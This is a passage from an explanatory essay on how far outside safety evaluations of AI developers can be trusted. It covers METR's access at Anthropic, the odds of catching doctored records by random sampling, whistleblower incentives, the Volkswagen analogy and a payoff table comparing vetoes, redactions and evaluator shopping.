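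An inspection is more credible when the evaluator chooses which records to read. Suppose a developer has doctored 10 of 100 internal records. If the developer makes the selection, the evaluator will see none of the doctored ones. An evaluator who picks five at random has a 42% chance of opening at least one, and an evaluator who reads 40 has a 99.6% chance. Either evaluator must still notice that something is wrong with the record. METR's autumn assessment fell between developer selection and free choice by the evaluator. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR worked from records and interviews without asking to try the unreleased models itself.

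Employees could also expose a staged inspection. Anthropic has promised to show the full version of each risk report to at least 200 employees, who would notice if an evaluator had received a different account. Brundage has proposed paying whistleblowers who report false claims about safety. Such a reward may be needed, because several people at Volkswagen knew for years about the software that cheated emissions tests, but outsiders uncovered the fraud.

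Regulators could also refuse to let Volkswagen sell new cars, and that power finally led the company to confess. An evaluator inside an AI company who suspects deception can say so publicly or leave.

### Agreeing before the results are known

Any developer that has a favourable report can publish it. Giving an evaluator access and promising to let it publish whatever it finds is much riskier for a developer that expects bad results than for one that expects good results.

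Suppose an evaluator gives a favourable report on 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones. A favourable report is worth $50 million to the developer, the same as being believed safe in the earlier examples, and an unfavourable one costs it $100 million. The table shows how much developers of safe and unsafe systems can expect to gain under different terms. The lenient evaluator in the third row approves 98% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones.

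| Terms | Average result for the safe developer | Average result for the unsafe developer | Who agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator publishes whatever it finds | Gains $35 million | Loses $55 million | Only the safe one |
| The developer can veto the report | Gains $45 million | Gains $15 million | Both |
| The developer picks a lenient evaluator, which publishes whatever it finds | Gains $47 million | Gains $20 million | Both |
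| The developer hires three evaluators and publishes only the best report | Gains $50 million | Gains $33 million | Both |

Under the terms in the first row, outsiders can infer that the developer is safe as soon as it agrees, before the evaluator starts work. The agreement works like the promise to pay for failures, because its cost depends on what the evaluator will find. If the developer has a veto, its agreement is not evidence of safety, and outsiders have to wait for the report. Redactions can have the same effect as a veto. If they removed the damaging findings from four in five unfavourable reports, the unsafe developer would gain about $1 million on average by agreeing.

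Anthropic's arrangement with METR moved towards the first row when the company gave up its veto, but Anthropic can still redact and can end the access. A developer that expected evaluators to find a problem could end the access before they found it. It could rule this out by committing to a fixed period, such as two years, and letting the evaluators publish a list of the requests it refused.

Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators. Outsiders would then learn nothing from the fact that a developer admits evaluators, just as they learn nothing from its accepting liability that every company must accept. But they would still have the evaluators' findings, including findings about companies that would otherwise have refused them access.
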